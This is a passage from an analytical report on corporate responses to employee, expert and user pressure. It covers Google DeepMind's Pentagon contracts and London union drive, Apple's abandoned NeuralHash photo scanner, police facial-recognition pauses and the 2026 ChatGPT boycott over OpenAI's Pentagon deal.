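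Fear of reprisal explains only part of the change. Google dismissed the Nimbus protesters in 2024, before Trump returned to office, and dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. Its managers had already decided that they wanted military customers and would put up with angry staff to get them. The threat made it much less likely that anyone could change their minds. Anthropic's refusal shows that a company could still say no, but Anthropic had written its limits into its contract before the dispute began, whereas Google had removed its own.

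### Resignations and the lifetime ban on criticism

Few people resigned immediately over the Pentagon deal. When Turner published his essay in July, he knew of only one other person who had, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Dean left in August but gave no public indication that the deal was the reason. Turner, who had criticised him for staying, acknowledged this.

Hassabis stepped down as chief executive the same day to become chairman, and several other senior researchers announced that they were leaving. Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that current and former employees described a "bruising internal fight over defense contracts", along with delayed models and earlier departures. If the contracts contributed to even one or two of these exits, they hurt Google more than the dozen resignations over Maven did. But leading AI researchers have many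 reasons to move, and the departures did not change the agreement.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She had stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Earlier, she had tried to raise Nimbus with colleagues, but a senior manager refused to let her discuss it at a team meeting. She says links she posted to articles containing the word "genocide" disappeared from internal channels.

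Liguori won a concession on a different subject, her contract's lifetime ban on criticising the company. She spoke publicly despite the ban. Other researchers also challenged it, warning that it could silence people who knew about dangers from AI (International Business Times UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026). In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who criticised it after leaving.

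Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google had already changed its contracts for new employees and said it did not apply the restriction to former ones. Google therefore gave up almost nothing by promising not to enforce the clause, whereas suing a new mother for criticising a war would have drawn far more attention than she had attracted herself. The promise could still matter a great deal to outsiders, who often depend on former employees to learn what an AI company is doing. But it is weaker than removing the clause, and by December Google was considering amending the older contracts.

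### The union drive in London

DeepMind's British staff began organising in February 2025, after Google dropped its weapons pledge. On 12 November 2026, the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied on their behalf to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles disputes over union recognition. The unions asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, puts the number of eligible staff at about 1,000. Google says it has acted in good faith and respects employees' right to decide whether to join a union.

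Research on other technology workers suggests that this progression is common. Sum and colleagues cite a finding by Tan, Luka and Mazo that taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicts later involvement in labour organising. This may be because activists learn how to organise and find out how little a petition can do. But the same people might have joined a union anyway, so the finding does not prove that the earlier activism causes the later organising.

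*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces. If the DeepMind unions win a ballot, Google will have to bargain with them, which it never had to do with the Alphabet Workers Union.

The range of issues Google would have to bargain over is less promising for the organisers, who want it to withdraw from its military contracts with the United States and Israel. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), Google argues that they may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. The law largely supports Google, because a union recognised through the statutory procedure gains the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and needs the employer's agreement to bargain over anything else.

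A union could still use its members' scarcity to seek that agreement. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years, which would make its staff much harder to replace than most of Google's. These employees have reason to stress their strength because they are campaigning for votes, but the departures in August make the claim plausible. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, though she does not expect one soon.

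The organisers also want individual employees to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Google could grant that by moving a few people to other work while keeping every contract, so this is the demand they are more likely to win. Researchers could then refuse to build targeting software, but Gemini is a general-purpose model, so work that improves it for schools or hospitals may also improve it for the Pentagon.

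## Apple's abandoned plan to scan photos for child abuse images

The security researchers who opposed Apple in 2021 had less obvious power than Google's staff, because most could not resign from Apple or take much revenue away from it. On 5 August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple delayed the plan after four weeks of criticism and abandoned it in December 2022, though there was no large boycott and there is no sign of lost sales. Child-safety campaigners have since pressed Apple to start looking for the images, and victims of abuse have sued.

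### How the scan was meant to work

Companies that look for these images usually search the photos on their own servers, where they can read them. Apple held the keys to photos in iCloud but did not scan them, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Apple wanted to find abuse images without learning anything about other photos, so it moved the first part of the search onto the phone. Engineers call this client-side scanning. In a security review of the design, Apple (2021) described the process:

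1. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, called a hash, using an algorithm named NeuralHash. A resized or black-and-white copy of a picture should get the same hash as the original.
2. The phone would compare this hash with an encrypted list of hashes of known abuse images. The encryption would hide the result, so the phone's owner could not tell whether a photo had matched.
3. The phone would attach an encrypted "safety voucher" to the upload, containing the hidden result and a low-resolution copy of the photo.
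4. Each matching voucher would supply one piece of a key. Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only once an account had about 30 of them.
5. The servers would check the opened copies with a second, secret hash, and an employee would then look at them. If they showed abuse, Apple would disable the account and report it.

The reports would go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which works with the American police and also supplied hashes for the list. NeuralHash could recognise only copies of listed pictures, so a parent's photo of a child in the bath was not a target.

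Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. In a test on 100 million ordinary photos, NeuralHash had produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold. (It called this margin "two orders of magnitude", but the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.)

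If 100 million people each stored 1,000 photos, an error rate of one in a million would produce 100,000 false matches, but they would almost never include 30 in the same account. For an account with $n$ photos and an error rate of $p$ per photo, the expected number of false matches is $\lambda = np$, and the chance of getting 30 or more is about

$$P = \sum_{k=30}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

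At one error per million photos, the chance of wrongly flagging an account reaches one in a trillion only when the account holds nearly 6 million photos. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful for someone who takes 30 nearly identical pictures of the same scene. Apple's reviewers should catch such a mistake. The formula also covers only accidents, but the critics were more worried about deliberate misuse.

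### The objections and Apple's replies

Critics mainly feared that governments would make Apple search for other material, such as protest flyers or pictures of dissidents. EFF called the design "a fully built system just waiting for external pressure". It pointed out that companies had already adapted technology built to find abuse images, using it to create a shared database of "terrorist" content that had no external oversight.

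Apple said in its *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) that it would refuse such demands. The list would include only images submitted by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments, and a reviewer who saw a protest flyer would not report it.

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), 14 security experts, including the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued that Apple could drop any of these protections under pressure. It had already moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and had removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Two friendly governments, such as Russia and Belarus, could also submit the same images.

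Apple's answer was reasonable for the software it planned to release in 2021, but for later versions it could offer little more than a promise. A government could order a company to build a scanner from scratch, but it is easier to refuse to create a tool than to refuse to adjust one already on every iPhone. Apple had resisted a demand to create a tool in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software for unlocking a phone.

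Critics also objected that nobody outside the child-safety organisations could inspect the images behind the list. Apple could not lawfully hold those images. It offered to let auditors confirm that the list contained only hashes the organisations had supplied. An auditor could catch Apple adding an image, but could not tell whether the organisations' images showed abuse. Apple relied on its reviewers to check that.

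The experts also doubted that the system would catch determined offenders, who could avoid it by switching off iCloud Photos. Abelson and colleagues cite a study of similar hashes in which nearly imperceptible changes let 99.9 percent of images escape detection.

### What the colliding images showed

NeuralHash was already on people's phones, hidden in the code of an earlier operating system. On 18 August a developer published a reconstruction of it. Within hours someone had produced a collision, two different images with the same hash, according to a Motherboard report quoted in Tsai's *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). Within two days, others had made images that matched the hash of a chosen picture and released a tool for making more.

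Apple responded that the version of NeuralHash with hash collisions was a generic one, not the final one (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

Framing an innocent person would have been much harder than making a collision. An attacker would have needed about 30 harmless-looking images that matched pictures on the secret list, and a way to get them into the victim's iCloud account. The images would also have had to get past the second hash and a human reviewer. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought attackers could do little more than "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images". He also said they would need NCMEC's hashes, though someone who already had known abuse images could have computed their hashes with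 the published code.

The collisions showed that strangers could fool a central part of the system within a day, but not that Apple would report innocent people. Apple's defence now depended more on its reviewers and on a second hash that outsiders could not test. The security expert Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the experts' report, thought Apple had considered the cryptography but not how attackers would treat the system as a whole (Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*).

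Accidental collisions were rare. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) describes a search of 1.43 million public images that found two pairs of different pictures with the same hash: a nail and a ski, and a hatchet and a worm. That is two in about a trillion pairs (Roboflow says two trillion, but this counts each pair twice), which Roboflow thought plausibly consistent with Apple's test.

Later work is less favourable to Apple. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that photos of faces collide far more easily than the hash's length would suggest, which matters because abuse images show people. Apple had found no false matches among about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of several per million.

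### Who took sides

An open letter against the plan had more than 6,600 individual signatures within four days of the announcement, according to The Hill's *Thousands sign open letter arguing against Apple plan to scan US iPhones*. The signatories included cryptographers, security researchers and lawyers. On 19 August about 90 civil liberties and human rights groups worldwide opposed the plan in a letter to Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, published by the ACLU (2021). They also opposed a separate feature that would warn children about sexual images in Apple's Messages app and, for those under 13, could notify a parent. The groups feared that notifying parents would expose gay and transgender children to hostile families.

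Apple employees posted more than 800 messages about the plan on an internal channel, according to Reuters' *Apple's child protection features spark concern within its own ranks* (2021). Many feared that repressive governments would exploit the scanner, but Reuters also found security employees who considered it a reasonable response to pressure over illegal material. Alex Stamos of Stanford University and other specialists complained that Apple had taken almost no part in earlier debates about how to do such scanning, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

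Child-protection groups mostly supported Apple. NCMEC called the plan "a game changer", and in a leaked memo it dismissed the critics as the "screeching voices of the minority", according to The Markup. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which collects reports of abuse images in Britain, urged Apple not to give up and signed two letters from other child-protection groups.

### From delay to abandonment

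Apple first tried to save the plan by adjusting it. In mid-August it published the threshold of 30 and said it would use only images that organisations in more than one country had supplied. ITPro's *Apple shifts stance on CSAM scanning following widespread criticism* describes this as a change of position. On 3 September Apple postponed the whole package to collect more input, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers.

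EFF (2021) credited the delay to activism, including petitions with 60,000 signatures. Abelson and colleagues praised Apple for delaying the launch after researchers had published attacks on NeuralHash. The activism and the attacks came in the same month, so we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed to the delay. Abelson and colleagues' report appeared six weeks after the delay, so it could have influenced only the later decision to abandon scanning.

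Apple released the Messages warnings in December 2021, without the notices to parents. A year later it dropped the photo scanner and announced an option to encrypt iCloud photos and backups so that Apple could not read them. EFF had long campaigned for such encryption. Cancelling the scanner was a reversal, as defined earlier, and Apple could have done it without offering the encryption. However, encryption on Apple's servers would not stop a future scanner on the phone, which could examine a photo before the phone encrypts it.

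In August 2023 Apple adopted the reasoning of the experts who had criticized its plan. Heat Initiative, a new child-safety group, had asked it to detect abuse images in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple privacy executive, replied in a letter that scanning everyone's stored photos would give data thieves new openings, and that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Two years earlier, he had defended the plan in the press, and Apple had answered "No" when asked whether governments could force it to add other images to the search. The letter shows that Apple now found the experts' argument useful. It is weaker evidence that the argument had changed Apple's mind, because the company also needed a principled reason to refuse new campaigners.

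### Why Apple gave way without a boycott

The scanner would have earned Apple nothing, so the main drawbacks of conceding (C) were disappointing child-protection groups and wasting the engineering work already done. American law requires a company to report abuse images it finds but doesn't require it to look for them, so Apple could leave iCloud as it was.

Refusing to drop the plan would mainly have damaged Apple's reputation. TechCentral's *Apple faces internal revolt over plan to scan users' iPhones* (2021) notes that Cook had long used privacy to market Apple against its Silicon Valley rivals. Apple sold about $192 billion worth of iPhones in its 2021 financial year, so losing one sale in a thousand would have cost it about $190 million a year in revenue. Nobody showed that that many buyers would leave, but Apple had little reason to take the risk when the scanner would bring in almost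 no revenue.

The experts were able to do this damage because they could test part of the system on their own computers, and because readers with no technical training could look at two different pictures and understand that the software had wrongly matched them. The experts' larger argument, that governments would misuse the scanner, was a prediction they could not demonstrate in the same way, but the collisions probably made people more willing to believe it.

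It also helped that Apple had not yet released the scanner. A company that withdraws an existing service may lose revenue, break contracts or anger its users. Google had to finish its Maven contract, and its Nimbus contract forbids it from cutting off the Israeli government. Apple had no customers waiting for the scanner. Google's censored Chinese search engine was also unreleased when Google ended it, though two cases are too few to show how often campaigns against planned products succeed.

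Critics can use this advantage only if they learn of a plan in time. Apple announced the scanner months before its planned launch and published much of its design. The Google employees who opposed the classified Gemini agreement, by contrast, published their letter on the day the company signed it.

A cancelled plan is also easier to revive than a dismantled product. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that NeuralHash remains on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed what the software now does. Outsiders can therefore verify less than they could if Apple had removed it, though its presence does not mean that Apple is scanning for abuse images.

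### The campaign to make Apple look

Child-safety groups have since tried to increase the pressure on Apple to act. Heat Initiative and the women's rights group UltraViolet demonstrated outside Apple's headquarters during its 2026 developer conference, according to UltraViolet's *At WWDC, Advocates Demand New CEO John Ternus Stop Enabling the Spread*. They called on John Ternus, Cook's chosen successor, to act immediately to stop people from creating and distributing abuse images. These campaigners can also threaten Apple's reputation, but their task is harder than the experts' was in 2021, because they want Apple to build something it has publicly called dangerous.

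The lawsuits put a price on refusing. In December 2024 a woman whose childhood abuse was recorded in images that still circulate sued Apple in federal court in California, on behalf of a possible group of 2,680 victims. The law under which she sued sets minimum damages of $150,000 for each victim. If a court tripled that amount, Apple would owe about

$$2{,}680 \times \$150{,}000 \times 3 \approx \$1.2\text{ billion},$$

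or roughly one day's revenue. The plaintiffs argue that Apple announced a way to detect the images and then failed to use it. The 2021 plan thus became evidence against the company, much as Facebook's old privacy promises did in New Mexico.

West Virginia's attorney general also sued in February 2026 and asked for a court order requiring Apple to detect abuse images effectively. Such an order would cost Apple more than the damages if it weakened customers' trust in the company's privacy protections. It could also make prosecutions harder, because American courts may exclude evidence from a warrantless search that the government forced a company to carry out.

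## Which demands companies granted, and how long the concessions lasted

Companies seem to concede demands that are peripheral to their business and resist those that are core to it. Uber gave up a council seat that earned it nothing, while Facebook kept collecting the data behind its advertising. This pattern is easier to test by comparing individual demands than whole campaigns, because campaigns such as the Google walkout won only some of their demands.

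### Sixteen demands compared

The times below run from the start of public pressure, or from the news report that set it off.

| Demand | Lever | Revenue touched | Result | Time to concession | Still stands in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber: leave Trump's council | Users | None | Reversal | 5 days | One-off act |
| Facebook: restrict outside apps | Users, regulators | Little | Standing rules | Days | Partly |
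| Facebook: improve privacy oversight | Regulator | Little, apart from the $5 billion penalty | Standing rule | 16 months | Yes, until 2040 |
| Facebook: limit data collection | Regulator | Most | Not granted | – | – |
| YouTube: keep advertisements off extremist videos | Advertisers | Its main business | Standing rules | 4 days | Largely |
| Facebook: ban Holocaust denial | Advertisers | Little | Standing rule | About 4 months | Unclear |
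| Facebook: answer to groups that hate speech harms | Advertisers | Little directly | Not granted | – | – |
| Google: leave Maven | Employees | $9–15 million | Reversal | 2 months | Overtaken by a wider Pentagon deal |
| Google: never build warfare technology | Employees | Possible future contracts | Standing rule, narrower | 2 months | No, ended in 2025 |
| Google: end forced arbitration | Employees | None | Standing rule, narrower | Under 4 months | Yes for harassment claims, by law |
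| Google: put an employee on the board | Employees | None | Not granted | – | – |
| Google: cancel the Chinese search engine | Employees, politicians | None at the time | Reversal | 11 months | No known revival |
| Google: leave Nimbus | Employees | Part of $1.2 billion | Not granted | – | – |
| Microsoft: stop serving Israel's military | Employees, press | Not public | Partial reversal | Under 2 months | Unclear |
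| Google: refuse classified work | Employees | Not public | Not granted | – | – |
| Apple: drop the photo scanner | Outside experts | None | Reversal | 16 months | Yes, but lawsuits challenge it |

Companies granted 11 of the 16 demands at least in part. As far as outsiders can tell, 14 of the demands affected little revenue, and companies granted ten of those. The other two concerned a main source of income. The FTC did not get limits on Facebook's data collection, but YouTube's advertisers got most of what they wanted.

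Companies usually gave way when little money was at stake. It is much less clear whether they resist core demands, because only two of the 16 demands were core ones. One of those two succeeded, and there would be a 46 percent chance of that result if the 11 successes had been spread at random across the 16 demands.

### The hard cases

Google changed its main advertising product within four days of the British government withdrawing its ads, because the change protected its revenue. The size of the business a demand affects is therefore a poor guide to the cost of conceding, since a demand can concern a company's largest business and cost almost nothing to meet.

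Google kept the Nimbus contract and dismissed about 50 employees, even though the contract was small compared with its total revenue.

However, the contract's value should be compared with what the protests cost Google rather than with its total revenue, because even a contract that is trivial for a company can be worth more than protesters can take away. Suppose Google's share of the contract was half, or $600 million, that it expected a 10 percent profit, or $60 million, and that replacing each of the 50 dismissed employees cost $400,000. The dismissals would then have cost $20 million, a third of the profit Google would have lost by leaving, even before any penalty for breaking an agreement with a government.

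### What "core" could mean

If "core" means current revenue, the claim is wrong for four of the five demands that companies rejected outright, because those demands affected little of that revenue.

Expected revenue better explains Google's recent conduct. By 2026 the company wanted military customers, so it had a reason to accept classified work that might lead to more. But Google had similar hopes in 2018 for two projects that it nevertheless gave up. Its sales staff had connected Maven to a $10 billion cloud contract, and its censored search engine might have reopened the Chinese market.

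Companies seem to have refused some demands more to keep control over decisions than to save money. Google refused to put an employee on its board, and Facebook refused regular accountability to civil rights groups. Either step would have cost almost nothing but given people outside management a lasting say in how the company was run. Facebook did accept an outside assessor for its privacy programme, but only when the FTC could take it to court.

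Every demand limits a company's control in some way, so the idea can be tested only with a narrower definition, such as a permanent transfer of a decision to someone outside management. The Nimbus demand doesn't meet that definition, because the protesters wanted Google to drop one customer.

People can easily pick one of the three meanings after seeing the result. If Google had kept Maven, people would probably now say that military cloud computing was core to its plans in 2018. YouTube's concession is also easier to call peripheral now than in March 2017, when analysts thought $750 million might be at risk.

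A fair test of the claim that companies grant peripheral demands and refuse core ones has to define "core" beforehand. One crude rule is that a demand is core if meeting it would lower the company's annual revenue by more than 1 percent for as long as the company kept its promise. Under this rule, YouTube's new controls were probably peripheral, so Google's concession fits the claim. Leaving the Nimbus contract was also peripheral, so Google's refusal to do so is evidence against the claim.

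### The 2020 halts on police facial recognition

Three further promises, made in the same week of June 2020, can be used to test the claim because it was not based on them. They concerned facial recognition software, which compares a photo with others to find the same person. Crockford, who directs a technology programme at the ACLU of Massachusetts, traces the campaign to May 2018, when the ACLU and dozens of other groups asked Amazon to stop selling its version, Rekognition, to government agencies. The groups extended the request to Microsoft and Google a year later.

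Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police, and Andy Jassy, who ran its cloud business, publicly defended their use of it, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. The protests over George Floyd's murder then drew attention to experiments showing that facial recognition software sometimes had difficulty identifying people with darker skin. IBM announced its exit from the business on 8 June, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use on 10 June, and Microsoft made its own promise on 11 June.

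| Company | Promise in June 2020 | Revenue from US police | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stop offering "general purpose" facial recognition | Not public | Holds a British contract that includes face matching |
| Amazon | Suspend police use for one year | Not public | Suspension continues, with exceptions |
| Microsoft | Sell none to US police until a national law governs it | None | Ban continues |

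Microsoft gave up no existing sales, because it supplied no US police departments at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Amazon and IBM probably gave up little, since FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon to extend pause on police use of facial recognition* reports that most departments bought from lesser-known firms. All three demands were therefore almost certainly peripheral under the 1 percent rule, and all three companies granted them.

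But the claim does not explain the timing. The demand was just as peripheral in 2018, yet Amazon resisted it for two years. R, the harm a company suffers by refusing, rose in 2020 because selling facial recognition to the police had suddenly become much more embarrassing. The police could also keep using their usual suppliers after the halts, much as the Pentagon found other companies to work on Maven.

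IBM's promise proved the weakest. Its letter to Congress, quoted in Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020), covered only "general purpose" face recognition, which left room for systems built for a particular customer. Later that year IBM won a £7 million contract for a British police database. IBM was to supply the platform for searches that used the police's own matching algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*.

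A larger British contract followed in 2023. Wilding reports in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM would build a £54.7 million platform to match people's fingerprints, and later their faces, against stored records for immigration officers and police. In September 2020, IBM had said this kind of search, which compares one face with many, was the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

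IBM told Wilding that the platform was not general purpose and could not process video, which it would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd. That defence is consistent with the letter's wording, but IBM had still agreed to supply the kind of search it had warned about. The contract was worth about $14 million a year over its first five years, or roughly 0.02 percent of IBM's revenue, so a company can fail to hold to a promise even when keeping it would cost very little.

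In May 2021, Amazon extended its suspension of police use of its facial recognition software "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The suspension is still in the service terms that its cloud division, AWS, updated in May 2026. It applies only when police departments compare faces in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. The same terms set rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use the tool in such investigations, so some agencies that are not police departments may still be able to use it.

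Microsoft still makes customers of its face service confirm that the service will not be used by or for a US police department. In 2024 the company also restricted Azure OpenAI, a separate service that gives customers access to OpenAI's models. Biometric Update reports that police anywhere in the world may not use it for real-time facial recognition on body-worn or dashboard cameras. Microsoft's promise about federal agencies was vaguer. FedScoop reports that Brad Smith, its president, said only that Microsoft would not supply them with facial recognition for uses that led to bias against women and minorities.

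### Rival explanations

The availability of substitutes helps explain why the boycotts had different results. Uber's riders could switch to Lyft and YouTube's advertisers could spend their money on television, but Facebook's users had no comparable alternative. Substitutes matter much less in explaining Apple's retreat, because most of its critics could embarrass the company without switching phones.

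Companies may also prefer demands that outsiders can check, because they get credit for meeting them. Everyone could see that Kalanick had left the council, and advertisers could read reports on where their advertisements had run. But Google did not appoint an employee to its board, although everyone could have seen that too. A demand that is easy to check helps a company prove that it has conceded, but may do little to persuade it to concede if it is unwilling.

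Division among managers is harder to assess because outsiders mostly learn of it through leaks, and a company that looked united may have been as divided as the others. Uber's technology chief had rejected Trump as his leader before Kalanick resigned from Trump's advisory council, and senior people at Google had worried about Maven before it became public. But Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, backed Anthropic's lawsuit in 2026, and Google still signed with the Pentagon.

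The prospect of regulation probably influenced the decisions on facial recognition. Amazon said it hoped Congress would use the year of its halt to write rules. Microsoft's Brad Smith had been asking for legislation for two years, and a Washington state bill that borrowed heavily from Microsoft's proposals had failed twice, while activists wanted outright bans. A voluntary halt let both companies argue for moderate rules from a better position. Facebook also faced the prospect of regulation in 2018, but it played no obvious part in Uber's decision.

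Starting early may also help a campaign. Belfield cites research by Cross, who found that expert groups are more persuasive when they have access to decision-makers and when a policy is at an early stage. The critics' success against Apple's scanner fits the finding about timing, since the scanner was unreleased.

Each of these factors raises R or lowers C, so the simple model can accommodate all of them. Its weakness is that it can also fit any decision a company makes. Outsiders rarely know R or C before the company decides, and they can always infer afterwards that it chose the option with the lower cost.

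### Why the evidence is weak

Sixteen demands are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, and the demands are not independent of one another. Google, including YouTube, received eight and Facebook five. Google's response to the Nimbus protesters also depended on what its managers had learned from Maven, so counting the two as separate tests overstates the evidence.

The famous cases are probably unrepresentative too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that activists made 200 demands that touched little revenue, and companies granted 20. If journalists covered every success but only one failure in 20, the record would contain 20 successes and nine failures. The apparent success rate would be 69 percent, although the true rate was 10 percent. The table's success rate for these demands is 71 percent, and the table doesn't contain enough information to rule out a similar distortion.

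Belfield mentions some less celebrated attempts, including open letters that several groups published in 2018 against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies. The letters had no clear success. The contracts were presumably small for the largest firms, so this may be a case of companies refusing a peripheral demand.

Successes can also go unnoticed. In April 2018, 50 signatories refused to work with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

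Core demands are probably rare because activists choose their demands, like their targets, based on the chance of success. If they seldom ask for what they expect a company to refuse, there is little evidence of how companies respond to such demands.

### What made concessions last

Public attention fades after a company concedes, and R falls with it. The promise then tends to last if keeping it costs the company very little or benefits it, or if someone can still penalize the company for breaking it.

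Concessions were protected most reliably when they had legal force. Facebook's privacy order runs until 2040 even if public anger over Cambridge Analytica fades, and a federal law now protects part of what Google employees won on arbitration through their walkout. YouTube's advertising controls had no legal backing, but they helped the company sell advertising. Apple also had a commercial reason to keep its promise, since it sells its phones partly on privacy.

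Once military work became more attractive to Google, the only remaining pressure to keep its weapons pledge came from employees, whom the company had become more willing to dismiss. Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct when keeping them became politically riskier and another advertiser boycott looked less likely.

The form of a promise may also affect how long it lasts. Amazon and Microsoft wrote theirs into terms that customers must accept, so ending them would require a visible change. IBM had published its letter on its website, and the page apparently disappeared in early 2022, according to archived copies found by TechSpot. That was the year before the larger British contract. Visible terms still depend on enforcement. When a former employee named Forrest accused Amazon of breaking its suspension, the company at first responded mainly that it had no legal obligation to keep it,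 according to Biometric Update. Amazon later denied the breach.

Microsoft's ban has been easy to continue because it stays in place until Congress acts. In September 2026 lawmakers were still trying to pass a bill requiring congressional approval for federal biometric systems (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Amazon's original suspension would have ended after a year, so the company had to decide to extend it. The deadline gave critics a date on which to press for more, though there is no evidence that this is why Amazon extended the suspension.

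A company can also keep a promise that doesn't cover the uses people later object to. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition (Hürriyet Daily News, *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*). Amazon's suspension covers police departments but not armies. A group of Amazon workers responded with a petition to end such sales (Saunders, 2026, *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate and cease facial recognition*). Two Google employees had foreseen this problem in 2018, when they called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

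## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

ChatGPT's users could leave almost as easily as Uber's riders could in 2017, because several rival chatbots offered much the same service. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Hours earlier the government had moved to blacklist a rival, Anthropic, for refusing the Pentagon's terms. The next day Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app at about four times the previous day's rate. Within three days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on stricter wording about surveillance, but the contract stayed in place. This is the closest test so far of what a user boycott can win from a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general AI models).

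### From political donations to the Pentagon

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, was already a few weeks old, having begun in early February. It spread through Reddit, Instagram and websites where people pledged to drop their paid subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. Its organisers objected to a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump. (A super PAC is a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections.) They also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement was screening résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model. The organisers counted more than 17,000 pledges, a number that TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* called difficult to verify. OpenAI did not respond publicly.

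Meanwhile Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over its Claude models. Both companies, along with Google and xAI, had signed Pentagon contracts in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude to wage lethal autonomous warfare or to put Americans under mass surveillance. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The main dates after that come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) and from Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*:

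| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | Trump orders federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth says he will label the company a supply chain risk |
| 27 February, hours later | OpenAI announces its own agreement |
| 3 March | Hegseth makes the label formal |
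| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |

The government usually reserves that label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Many users accused OpenAI of opportunism because Sam Altman, its chief executive, had publicly supported Anthropic's position before signing the contract. A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

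### What the first week's figures measured

The best-known figure, from the app data firm Sensor Tower, is a 295 percent rise in US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app between Friday and Saturday (Lee, 2026, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*). Over the four days to 3 March, uninstalls averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days. Lee gave no count of uninstalls, so these percentages don't show how many people left. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalled the app each day (an invented figure), four days at triple that rate would remove an extra 0.8 percent of users. Some people who uninstalled the app may also have kept using ChatGPT in a browser.

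US downloads of ChatGPT rose 14 percent on Friday, then fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Sunday's total was only about 6 percent below Thursday's.

Daily use fell by similar amounts, 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but Lee puts it only 2 percent below the previous week. Most of the weekend's fall was probably normal, since people use ChatGPT at work and school. Lee puts visits to ChatGPT's website 17 percent below the week before, but the dates given suggest a comparison between a Sunday and a Monday, which would exaggerate the fall.

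Claude's gains were large relative to its size. It reached first place among free US iPhone apps on Saturday, and on Monday it passed ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time. Its US daily users grew by about 27 percent over three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so if that ratio held in the United States, Claude's new users would equal less than half of 1 percent of ChatGPT's. As with Lyft in 2017, first place in the iPhone chart was a poor measure of how much business the boycott's target had lost.

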